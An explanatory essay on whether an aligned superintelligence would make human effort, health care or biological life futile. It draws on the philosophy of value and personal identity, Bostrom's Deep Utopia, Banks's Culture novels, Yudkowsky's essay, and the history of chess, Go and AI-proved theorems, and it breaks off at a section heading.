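# Would an aligned superintelligence make biological human life futile? Health, identity and merging with AI

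## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some people who run AI companies expect one within a few years. It might do every job better than a person could, cure diseases and stop ageing, and it might offer people a way to leave their bodies and live on as machines. If it did what people wanted, much of what they now do to stay alive and useful could lose its purpose. Some people now ask whether biological human life would lose its purpose too.

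A medical student of 25 might go running, sleep eight hours a night and wear a bicycle helmet to protect her brain. She accepts the effort and inconvenience now for the sake of a career and a healthy old age. She might then read in Windows Central's *Elon Musk says going to medical school will be pointless* that Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thinks this will be true in three years. Fortune (2026) reported his forecasts that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and that saving for retirement will stop mattering within 10 or 20 years. In November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicted major progress in curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months and spoke of "death becoming a choice". TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quoted him and added that people have been promising breakthroughs in 12 to 18 months ever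 since ChatGPT came out. The dates may well be wrong, but the student still has a problem if there is a fair chance that the change comes while she is alive.

Someone raised the health part of her problem in an online forum post titled *Are healthy choices effective for improving live expectancy anymore?* The poster reasoned that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with human-level abilities in every area) could presumably repair whatever damage a bad lifestyle had done, while an unaligned one would leave everyone dead. If human scientists cure ageing without AGI, old damage probably won't matter either. That leaves few plausible futures in which eating well makes a person live longer.

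### Three meanings of "futile"

If the student decided that her efforts were futile, she could mean any of these:

1. Human effort would achieve nothing that machines could not achieve better.
2. Biological life would be worth less than machine life.
3. Care of the body now would make no difference to how long one lives.

These can be called the effort claim, the worth claim and the care claim. Each can be true while the other two are false, though they are easy to confuse. Musk's remark about medical school is an effort claim, and the forum post argues for a care claim. Neither the remark nor the post gives any reason to think that life in a human body is worth less than life in a machine.

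Suppose that by 2045 machines do all medicine, science and building better than people do, that nobody can yet reverse ageing, and that a human life is as good as any life a machine could have. Then the effort claim is true, but the worth claim is false. The care claim is also false, because a student who ruined her lungs in her twenties may die before the treatment arrives. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, compares this to an elf in Tolkien's Middle-earth who oversleeps on the day the last ship leaves for the Undying Lands and reaches the docks a few minutes late. Steele wonders whether people now in middle age are in the elf's position. If they are, a few extra years of ordinary life could gain them centuries.

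The worth claim could be true on its own in a world where machine minds have far richer lives than people but are no better at medicine and rather worse at politics. Human doctors would still save patients whom no machine could save. Ageing would still be uncured, and people could still add years to their lives by looking after their hearts.

The care claim could come true without AI. If human researchers announced a cheap and complete cure for ageing and its diseases next year, a few years of smoking would barely shorten a person's life. The cure would also be a major human achievement, and it would not make life in a body worse than life in a machine. Similarly, if an asteroid were going to kill everyone next year, running would not lengthen the student's life.

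The care claim concerns only the length of life. As the poster conceded, sleep and exercise also affect how a person feels this week, and that benefit matters to the decision about health whatever happens to lifespans. Some people may already be acting on the claim. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, told an American television programme that many AI researchers had started smoking to show how firmly they believe AI will cure cancer. Gruber (2026) pointed out in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* that Sankar named nobody. His remark is therefore poor evidence about AI researchers, though it fairly illustrates what someone who really believed the care claim might do.

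### Instrumental and final value

The effort claim depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value if it is good because it brings about something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. If asked why running is good, the student will answer that it keeps her healthy. If then asked what is good about health, she may name something that health makes possible, or she may say that being healthy is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives much the same example, along with the reason such questions must stop somewhere. If one thing is good only because of a second, and the second only because of a third, something at the end of the chain must be good for its own sake.

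The example appears in Plato's *The Republic*. The speakers place gymnastics, medical treatment and ways of making money among the disagreeable things that people choose only for their results, and knowledge, sight and health among the things that people want both for themselves and for their results.

A machine can remove a thing's instrumental value by providing a better way to achieve the same end. If a pill gave the student everything that running gives her, she would have no health reason to run. Health would be just as valuable as before, only easier to get. So even if the effort claim is true, it threatens only the instrumental value of human effort, and how bad that would be depends on how much of a human life has final value. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates for final value includes life, consciousness and activity, health and strength, knowledge, friendship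 and experiences of achievement. A superintelligence could give people some of these, but others are harder to provide. For example, nobody else can have the student's friendships for her. This difficulty is greatest in what Nick Bostrom calls a post-instrumental world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Many philosophers write "intrinsic value" when they mean final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguished the two. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. The difference matters for things people make. Someone may treasure a scarf for its own sake because their grandmother knitted it, even if a factory scarf matches it stitch for stitch. If that attitude makes sense, a proof or a poem could have final value partly because a human made it,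 even if a machine could make a better one.

Something can be good for a person without making the world better. Good health is good for a villain, for example, but the world may be no better for it. The worth claim could mean that machine life is better for whoever lives it, which is what a person thinking of leaving her body would want to know. It could also mean that machine lives add more good to the world than human lives do, which matters more to someone asking what kind of mind should inherit the Earth.

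### What "aligned" assumes

The question is about an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts on the interests and values of the people it serves. People may fail to build such a system, and anyone deciding today whether to take up smoking has to allow for that. Assuming alignment separates the fear that AI will go badly from the stranger worry that human life might lose its point even if AI goes well.

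The word "aligned" doesn't specify whom the system serves. It could serve one owner, a company, a government or everyone alive, and an AI perfectly aligned with its owner might never offer the student a cure. Even if a cure existed, the student might still not get it. In one of the futures in the forum post, there is a cure for ageing, but medical regulations keep it from most people.

It also leaves open which of their wishes count. A smoker wants a cigarette and wants to be rid of the habit, and an AI that acts on her values has to do something about the conflict. The same difficulty arises for work. One person who replied to the forum post wrote that an AGI that freed people from ever having to do anything again "would not be an aligned one". That is right if people have a deep interest in being needed, whatever they may feel about Monday mornings. Someone who thinks people would be happier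 without any necessary work could call the same machine perfectly aligned. So the word "aligned" does not settle how much an aligned AI would leave for people to do. (The effort claim might be true in either case, since a machine that holds back could still have done the job better.)

An aligned AI wouldn't necessarily work quickly, either. Another respondent expected that an aligned AGI with limited power would need years or decades to learn enough biology to repair people's bodies or to move people out of them intact.

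### Routes to merging with AI

Merging with AI means joining a human mind to AI, by anything from a device in the head to full replacement of the brain. An implant, or brain-computer interface, leaves the brain in place and reads signals from it or sends signals to it. Gradual replacement swaps small parts of a working brain for artificial ones until none of the original is left. Scan-and-copy records a brain's structure and runs a model of it elsewhere, with or without destroying the brain. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* treats gradual replacement and scan-and-copy as two forms of mind uploading, the general name for moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

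To address whether a person would survive uploading, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asked whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Even if the upload were conscious, it might not be the same person. If the student had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule, the twin would have experiences just like hers but would still be someone else.

### What makes someone the same person

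Personal identity here means whatever makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. "Same" means one person rather than two, as when a woman points to a girl in an old class photograph and says "that's me". When people say that illness or religion has made someone "a different person", they mean that the person's character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing these two senses, because a person who has changed must still exist afterwards.

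Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward psychological views, 17% biological views, and 12% further-fact views. The rest were unsure, did not know the issue well, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave some other answer.

Psychological views rely on two relations, connectedness and continuity. Psychological connectedness consists of direct mental links between two times, such as a memory of an event or an intention that the person later carries out, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Suppose that memories are the only links, and that a woman of 80 remembers being 40 but remembers nothing of being 10. At 40, she did remember being 10. At 80 she has no direct link to the girl of 10, but she is continuous with her because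 both are connected with the woman at 40.

According to psychological-continuity views, this chain makes the old woman and the girl one person. Direct memory alone is not enough, because of an objection that Thomas Reid made famous in the eighteenth century. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If identity depended only on direct memory, the woman of 80 would be the woman of 40, and the woman of 40 would be the girl, but the woman of 80 would not be the girl, which is impossible. Even a chain of memories has gaps, since nobody remembers dreamless sleep. Defenders therefore count other links, such as beliefs, most of which last through the night. A person holds them in the morning because she held them while asleep. Defenders require earlier mental states to cause later ones in the right way, but they disagree about whether copying the contents of one brain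 into another would count. Many also require that nobody else be continuous with the earlier person at the same time, which matters once copies are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have held some version of the psychological-continuity view.

Biological views tie a person's survival to a living organism or to a brain. If the student is an organism, she was once an embryo with no mental life, and she would still exist in an irreversible vegetative state. The organism and brain views disagree about what would happen if surgeons moved the student's brain into another head. She goes with it if she is her brain, but if she is an organism, she stays behind with an empty skull, and the surgeons have only moved an organ, as they would in a liver transplant. Most people find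 that hard to believe, and defenders of the organism view generally admit that this is a strong objection. They reply that a healthy human animal certainly seems to think, so if the student is something other than the animal, she and the animal are two separate thinkers in the same place.

According to further-fact views, survival is something beyond all the facts about bodies, brains and memories. The traditional candidate is an immaterial soul, which Plato and Descartes believed in. Trenton Merricks is the clearest defender of another version, on which physical and psychological continuity are good evidence of survival but don't guarantee it, and no informative rule states what survival requires. If a view of this kind is correct, two operations could be alike in every detail a scientist could measure, and yet the patient might survive only one. Asking whoever woke up would not help, because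 she would give the same answers in both cases.

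## Life in a world where machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores what would follow if the effort claim were true. His earlier *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with the ways AI could go wrong. *Deep Utopia* supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in what he calls a solved world, a post-instrumental world in which people can also reshape their own bodies and minds. He asks what would give life a point there.

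Bostrom wrote the book as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with student questions, a blackout and a dean who cuts one lecture short. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said he meant to help readers think, not to defend a thesis. Readers therefore have to piece together his position, and his interviews help.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

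In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people have no jobs because machines do all paid work better and more cheaply. In deep redundancy, people also have no practical reason to make an effort in their free time.

People's desire for more won't keep them in jobs if machines can meet it better and more cheaply. Bostrom agrees that people always want more, which is a common reason for doubting that jobs will run out. Two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht can't both have it, however rich they become, but their rivalry gives no shipbuilder a job if machines build better and cheaper yachts than people can. Past experience doesn't settle the matter either. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom reckons that they work perhaps 25% less and have taken most of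 the gain as extra consumption. They could choose to keep working because employers still wanted their labour.

A few jobs might last because customters want a human being to do them. Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians in an interview recorded by Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. For everyone else he proposes a culture of leisure that would educate people for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that a similar idea is a common response to worries about automation. On this view, people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. A surgeon who misses her colleagues and the pleasure of using a skill could join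 an orchestra.

That response depends on the other activities still having a purpose. Suppose machines do all the medicine, so the medical student never becomes a doctor and takes up running and Italian instead. Then nanobots (microscopic robots) begin to condition people's bodies while they sleep, and an AI learns to edit people's brains so that they wake up speaking Italian. If she ran to stay healthy and studied to speak the language, her hobbies are now as unnecessary as her medical degree. Exercise and study are two of Bostrom's examples of deep redundancy, and he thinks the loss of jobs is a superficial problem by comparison.

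Deep redundancy also requires much better technology. To put Italian into the student's head, a machine would have to read up to trillions of synapses and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out how to add the language without damaging what is already there or altering her personality, and physically make the changes. Bostrom considers this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, he says, the best ways to change one's own mind in detail are old ones such as reading, talking and meditating. So for a period, perhaps a long one, people may have no jobs but still have practical reasons to study.

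Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds its soft parts together. People have always had to do things like earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these demands give their lives a shape. Without these demands, people might lose that shape and become contented "pleasure blobs".

### The argument to futility

The worry can take the form of an argument:

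1. In a solved world, a machine could produce any result that a person could produce by effort, at least as well and with less trouble.
2. If a machine could do that, nobody has a good reason to make an effort for the sake of a result.
3. The only good reason to make an effort is the result it produces.
4. So nobody in a solved world has a good reason to make an effort.
5. A life in which a person never has a good reason to make an effort is futile.
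6. So every human life in a solved world is futile.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Bostrom thinks five kinds of value would survive: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. The Independent reports that he calls them "five rings of defence". If pleasure and rich experience can make a life good without any effort, premise 5 is false. If some activities are worth doing for their own sake, premise 3 is false. Social ties are a reason to doubt premise 1, because some results consist partly in a particular person bringing them about, and a machine can't produce those.

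### What survives, and what doesn't

Pleasure is the easiest item on the list to preserve, because it can feel just as good when it serves no purpose. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly and that it might turn out to be the most important one. They tend to imagine an addict on a dirty mattress. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* offers a better picture, in which someone in a solved world could walk through the woods at sunrise and feel the joy that a parent felt at the birth of a first child.

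That walk already includes what Bostrom calls experience texture, the mental content that comes with the pleasure. A person can enjoy contemplating something beautiful, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, and in some traditional ideas of heaven people do little else. Someone who reads Shakespeare with full attention isn't producing anything, so a machine that reads faster or writes better plays doesn't make the reading redundant. A machine could even improve the experience by giving the reader the sensitivity of a great critic.

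People may also want to do things, and some activities are plausibly worth doing for their own sake. A machine that sings better than a student still can't do her singing for her. Many activities need a goal, though. To play golf, people have to try to get the ball into the hole, even though nobody needs it to be there. Bostrom calls this kind of goal an artificial purpose. Golfers make the game possible by ruling out the easy method of carrying the ball to the hole. People in a solved world would have to rule out many more easy methods, including asking an AI, but they could do it in the same way, by making the permitted means part of the goal.

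A golfer's purpose may still seem a little fake, so Bostrom looks for real ones. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants Anna to do a certain thing herself. Then she has a purpose that she didn't invent and can't hand over to a machine. Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing Bostrom, gave the example of a friend who asks an AI to write a wedding speech. The speech might be excellent and still disappoint the couple. Traditions can work in the same way. If robots performed a community's rituals while its members stayed at home, the members would not have kept the tradition going.

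People could also deliberately create such purposes. In Alexander's example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to rescue. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and it is, because the first person has created a problem just to give the second something to solve. The wedding speech avoids this because the couple wanted to hear from their friend and weren't trying to give the friend a purpose.

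Bostrom expects that people would discover more of these gentler reasons, which he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but become visible only after sunset. They are hard to notice at present because illness and injustice rightly take up most of people's attention.

Bostrom concedes that people would lose the purpose they get from being needed for results that someone else could supply equally well. A family wants food and a patient wants to live, and neither wish depends on who provides the food or the cure. Breadwinners and medical researchers take pride in meeting such wishes, but in a solved world machines would meet them.

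How much it matters depends partly on what makes a life meaningful. Hammerton explains that, according to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. People whose efforts are redundant could not meet that condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, probably better than people can now, and he asks why that should not be enough. He then develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a person can live meaningfully without producing anything good. Anyone who thinks a hermit's life of contemplation can be meaningful even if it helps no one already partly agrees with him.

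### Keeping fit and raising a child

Running is the easier case, because the student may enjoy the movement and the light on the river even if nanobots keep her fit. She can aim to run ten kilometres in fifty minutes without artificial help, and a friend may want her company. If she never liked running, she can stop and still be fit.

Suppose an AI nanny is better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis notes that Bostrom considers the unpleasant consequence that every instance of what he calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would then do the child some harm. Artificial purpose doesn't solve this problem, because a father who refuses the nanny for the sake of a challenge harms his child, whereas a golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole makes life harder only for himself.

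The case for raising the child oneself has to rest on the relationship. Bostrom told Bi that continuing an existing relationship between two particular people has value. If a robot that looked exactly like the father took his place, something of value would be lost even if nobody noticed, at least for people who care about truth in their relationships. This casts doubt on the idea that the nanny is better overall, because although it may do everything a father does better than he can, it isn't the person the child has loved since she was two.

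This defence works less well for newborns, who have hardly any existing relationships to continue. It also leaves open how much worse a human upbringing could be before the relationship no longer made up for it. Hardly anyone thinks parents should give their baby to a slightly more patient couple next door, but courts do take children away from parents who treat them very badly. If the machine's advantage were modest, or confined to particular tasks, parents could let the machine teach fractions and still put the child to bed themselves. They would have less to do than parents have now, but unlike playing golf, what they did would matter to someone else.

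### Where critics find the answer incomplete

Hammerton has two main complaints about Bostrom's philosophy. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. He also describes one plausible theory on which life in utopia is meaningful, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Both complaints are fair. They weaken the claim that a solved world would be better than this one more than the claim that life there would not be futile, because a life can have less meaning than a doctor's has today and still be well worth living. Bostrom does say that ending existing suffering might be reason enough to prefer a solved world to the present one.

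Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Suppose scientists could predict from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much she could lift. The winner of a weightlifting contest would then be whichever of the few people with the best genes had missed the fewest training sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. The problem is that everyone would know the result in advance and nobody could say what counts as an unfair advantage. It has little to do with machines being stronger than people, since forklifts have long been stronger without spoiling weightlifting. Team games would hold out better, because a gust of wind can still decide a match.

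He has similar doubts about religion. A superintelligence might work out which religion is true, if any. If none is true, believers lose their religious purposes. If one is true, and people know exactly what each act of worship achieves, going to church may come to feel like an administrative chore.

Alexander prefers zones without the helpful machines, an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die unless her companions saved her, which would bring back real need. People would have to decide whether to allow zones where she could not call for the machines even if she changed her mind, and Alexander suggests that politics of this kind could itself be a source of meaning. A machine could give them excellent advice, but if the decision is legitimate only when the people who live under it make it, they could not delegate it, just as the wedding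 guest could not delegate the speech.

Among the philosophers who have started to reply to the book, Agatonović (2025) stresses that work has traditionally been a means of self-realization, a way for people to develop and express what they are. A hobby can partly serve this purpose. A carpenter could still learn what he is capable of by making a chair in a world full of better ones, but he would not learn that his neighbours rely on him.

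### The Culture

Iain M. Banks set his Culture science fiction novels in a society of thirty trillion people, where superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and the main population centres. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes factories that run themselves and human labour that is indistinguishable from play. People have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command, with no side effects, and their education continues until they die.

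The Culture therefore has plenty of pleasure, experience and games. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) compares it with the world of *The Grasshopper*, by the philosopher Bernard Suits, where everything becomes a game and so nothing is entirely serious. Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless", and he thought his citizens would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty.

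Banks gave them two remedies. The first is to adjust how much supervision automated production needs until it matches the amount that people and machines want to do. This purpose is artificial, even if the supervision looks like a job. The second is Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilizations and tries to steer the less advanced ones towards something better. Its purpose is real, because people outside the Culture are suffering. But most citizens take no part, and he wrote only that Contact lets them feel "vicariously useful".

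Horza, the protagonist of Banks's *Consider Phlebas*, finds the Culture's way of life contemptible. He belongs to neither side in the war between the Culture and the Idirans, a religious empire bent on conquest, but he fights for the Idirans. On Heath's reading, Horza is drawn to their seriousness. Their lives have what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation: they judge some desires to be worthier than others, however strongly anyone feels them. The Culture, by contrast, gives a warship the joking name *What are the Civilian Applications?* More pleasure for the Culture's citizens would not answer Horza's objection, because he isn't complaining that they are unhappy. But the Idirans' seriousness comes with a holy war. Banks also held that "we make our own meanings", and if he was right, the Idirans made theirs too without realizing it.

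Heath raises another problem for Bostrom's hopes about tradition. Cultures used to survive partly because they were useful. For instance, a people under constant military threat celebrated courage in battle, and an industrial society valued punctuality. Once machines have solved the practical problems, he argues, cultures compete only on how well they spread, and the one that most appeals to people's tastes wins. If he is right, the traditions that last may be the most attractive ones, which are not necessarily the ones that give a life depth.

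### "Amputation of Destiny"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long worried about superintelligence, thinks the Culture has a more basic flaw. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is part of Fun Theory, a series on what kind of future people would enjoy living in. He complains that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences and that its citizens live for about four centuries without getting any smarter. When they want something, the Minds provide it instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves.

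Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds exist at all. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan could have managed without them. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense if there were no lion and the children led the armies. The Minds likewise do not need the people of the Culture, "and yet the humans need to be needed".

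In his view, Contact's good works can't justify the lives of the humans who join in, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster. Rescuers also eventually run out of people to rescue. Either life in the Culture is good enough to justify itself, or the Culture should change it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree about what people would lose but disagree about whether anything can make up for it. A reader named Robin objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was only stating his own intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that when people disagree about what they ultimately want, he knows no way to argue except by sharing the mental images behind the preference. That seems right, but it means anyone who is happy to have Aslan around has no reason to change their mind. Another reader said he was never going to be the main character anyway, so he saw no reason to care. Most people could say the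 same, but they can now be important to a family or a small town, and the Minds would threaten that too.

Yudkowsky proposes two remedies. The first is to build a superintelligence that is not sentient, at least to begin with. It would be a very powerful tool with no experiences of its own, so it could not outshine people as another character would. He adds that nobody can undo creating a new kind of sentient mind, which is a reason to wait until people are wiser. The second remedy is for people to grow more intelligent at what he calls a eudaimonic rate, a pace that makes for a good life, until they become Minds themselves.

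The first remedy removes the rival but still leaves people redundant. People don't feel overshadowed by a calculator, but a non-sentient machine could still cure every disease before the student finished her first year of medical school. It would also have to hold back to leave her anything to do.

The first comment under the essay objected to the second remedy. The commenter argued that among six billion people (the world's population in the essay), somebody's ideal pace will be as fast as possible. That person soon becomes a Mind and can make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, so the original problem returns, now caused by a human-born Mind. The superintelligence could forbid this, but the commenter found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because other people are not ready for anyone that smart.

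Yudkowsky replied that time need not pass at the same speed for everyone. Suppose Anna wants to double her abilities every year she experiences, while Ben wants to double his every ten years. If the superintelligence runs Anna's mind at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, both double their abilities once per calendar decade. Anna grows as fast as she wants in the time she experiences, and Ben doesn't fall behind. Yudkowsky also mentioned an alternative, which was to fence off people who grow too fast.

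Both solutions have drawbacks. A later commenter pointed out that people would care a great deal about how fast they ran, and that different speeds would divide society by who could talk to whom. Anna would hear Ben's speech at ten times its normal speed. Fencing her off would protect Ben from competing with her, but he would still know she was far ahead of him. Both solutions also need an authority strong enough to control everyone's growth, and that authority would have more influence over human destiny than any human. Yudkowsky could answer that a referee without feelings or ambitions is easier to live with than Aslan, but humans would still be the main characters only because the referee kept it that way.

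### When other people prefer the machine

Much of the case against futility now rests on what people want from one another. Existential ennui is the fear that machines will meet every human wish at least as well as another human could. A machine could be a better colleague, a better listener and a funnier guest. People would then have to live with their own inferiority, and they might have to do so alone because their friends would prefer the machine's company.

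Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who already prefers the AI to some of her other friends. He found this a little scary, since next year he might be one of them. This is only one story, but it shows how people could lose their role as confidants without anyone deciding on it, as their friends call them less often.

This matters for Bostrom's example of Anna and Ben. If Ben wants Anna herself to come to dinner, no machine can take her place. But a charming enough machine might make him stop wanting that, and then Anna would lose her purpose. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Bostrom admitted that better AI companions would remove one way people are useful to each other. He was unsure whether the preference for human company reflects anything deeper than the habits of an older generation. Greenberg said he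 would find much less meaning in talking to something with no inner experience. Bostrom thought people might stop thinking about whether their companions have inner experience, and added that some of the companions might be conscious anyway.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested creating many new people with little desire for status, so that everyone alive today could impress somebody. The new people's admiration could be sincere, but it would have the same defect as the pledge to be sad about Everest, because someone would have created the need to give others the satisfaction of meeting it.

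People do not usually choose whom to love by comparing abilities. A widow who misses her husband would not be consoled by a wittier man, and two old friends share forty years of history that no newcomer can have. Ties like these could survive even if AIs were much better company. The people most at risk are those who have not formed such ties yet, such as a shy teenager who has a perfect companion on her phone and never has to face the awkwardness of making a friend. An AI that served her interests might sometimes tell her to spend time with other people.

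## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines overtook people

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, and in 2016 another program beat one of the best Go players in the world. In 2026 AI began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These fields give a partial test of the worry that effort becomes pointless once a machine does better. People's behaviour can show what they wanted from an activity, but it can't settle whether the activity is worth doing, since people sometimes waste their time.

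### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Chess has still grown in popularity. The website Chess.com had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022, according to its *Chess Stats* page. By November 2026 it had more than 277 million (Averre, 2026, *Chess is booming*), and its users had played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of the year, or about 30 million a day.

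These figures overstate how many people play, because many accounts are dormant. Fewer than 10 million people used the site on an average day in early 2026. Some of the growth also comes from people who used to play in clubs or at home and now play on their phones. Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy that ranked first in 63 countries, so the strength of the machines probably did little to attract people. But it didn't keep people away either, and most members joined more than 20 years after Deep Blue's victory.

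Audiences still want to watch people play chess, even though programs play it better. Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov met in Geneva for the world championship in November 2026, and ChessBase's *Chess by the Numbers* (2026) describes an official website where fans could look up their record against each other.

It is harder to say whether people play better than they did in 1997. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, from 2014, is higher than Kasparov's 2851, from 1999, but a rating measures a player's results against other players of the time, so it can rise without anyone finding better moves.

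Chess is an easy case for people who think effort still has a point when machines do better. Its rules already exclude machines, since consulting a program during a game is cheating, and hardly anyone ever played to produce something other people needed. Nearly all players were also used to being worse than someone else, so the few at the very top had the most to lose. A club player in 1996 had no hope of beating Kasparov, and her evenings at the club changed little when a computer could beat him too.

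### Go

Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career and 18 international titles, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He said he was retiring because even if he became number one through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

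Lee Sedol had lost more than his rank. He had thought of Go as an art form bound up with his character, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI defeat*, and in 2024 he said that losing had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". A player who only wants to be the best human can ignore the machine, but that is harder for someone who believed that great moves express a great player's personality, because a program with no such personality found better ones.

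Lee wrote in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, though he was writing for the blog of Google, which owns AlphaGo's maker. The professionals who kept playing also got better. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Using a strong Go program and 58 billion simulated positions, they estimated a player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. They counted a smaller shortfall as a better decision.

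According to Scientific American's account of the study, the quality of human Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in play. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

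An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), gives some reason to trust this kind of measure. Across almost a million moves in the early and middle parts of games, the average gap between the human's move and the AI's was 3.43 for eventual winners and 3.88 for eventual losers. The gap is smaller for winners, as it should be if the measure works, but the difference is tiny compared with the variation from move to move (an effect size of 0.084 standard deviations). A small difference is expected if the result of a game depends on many moves that each matter a little.

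None of this measures whether the players found Go as meaningful as before. People can improve at something while enjoying it less, and some observers think that has happened. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by reproducing a program's moves and no longer develop a style of their own. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, goes further and says creativity has gone. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because the study counted a move as new if no professional had played it before, even if a program had suggested it.

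Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, has responded to the machines very differently from Lee, who gave up because no effort could put him on top. Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and 37.5% of his moves match its recommendations, against an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). In July 2026 he played a three-game match against the program KataGo with a head start of two stones. In the first game, KataGo's opening ruined everything he had prepared, and he apologised afterwards for losing so easily. He came back to win the match, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported as a first. Shin had accepted that he wouldn't be on top and was trying to find out how big a head start he needed. That purpose is artificial, but he evidently cared about it.

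### What AI proved in 2026

Continued human effort is harder to justify in mathematics than in chess or Go. A theorem counts even if a machine proves it, and theorems have practical uses. If machines supply them faster, people lose some of their reason to prove theorems themselves.

At the start of 2026, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, had been solved. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and over the next ten weeks it published hundreds of other results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the announcement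 was four pages long and the formal proof had 17 million lines of code. People outside the profession could contribute too. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to solve for decades.

After the September announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the effort claim to his own work. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he says he does not expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

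### Are theorems the point?

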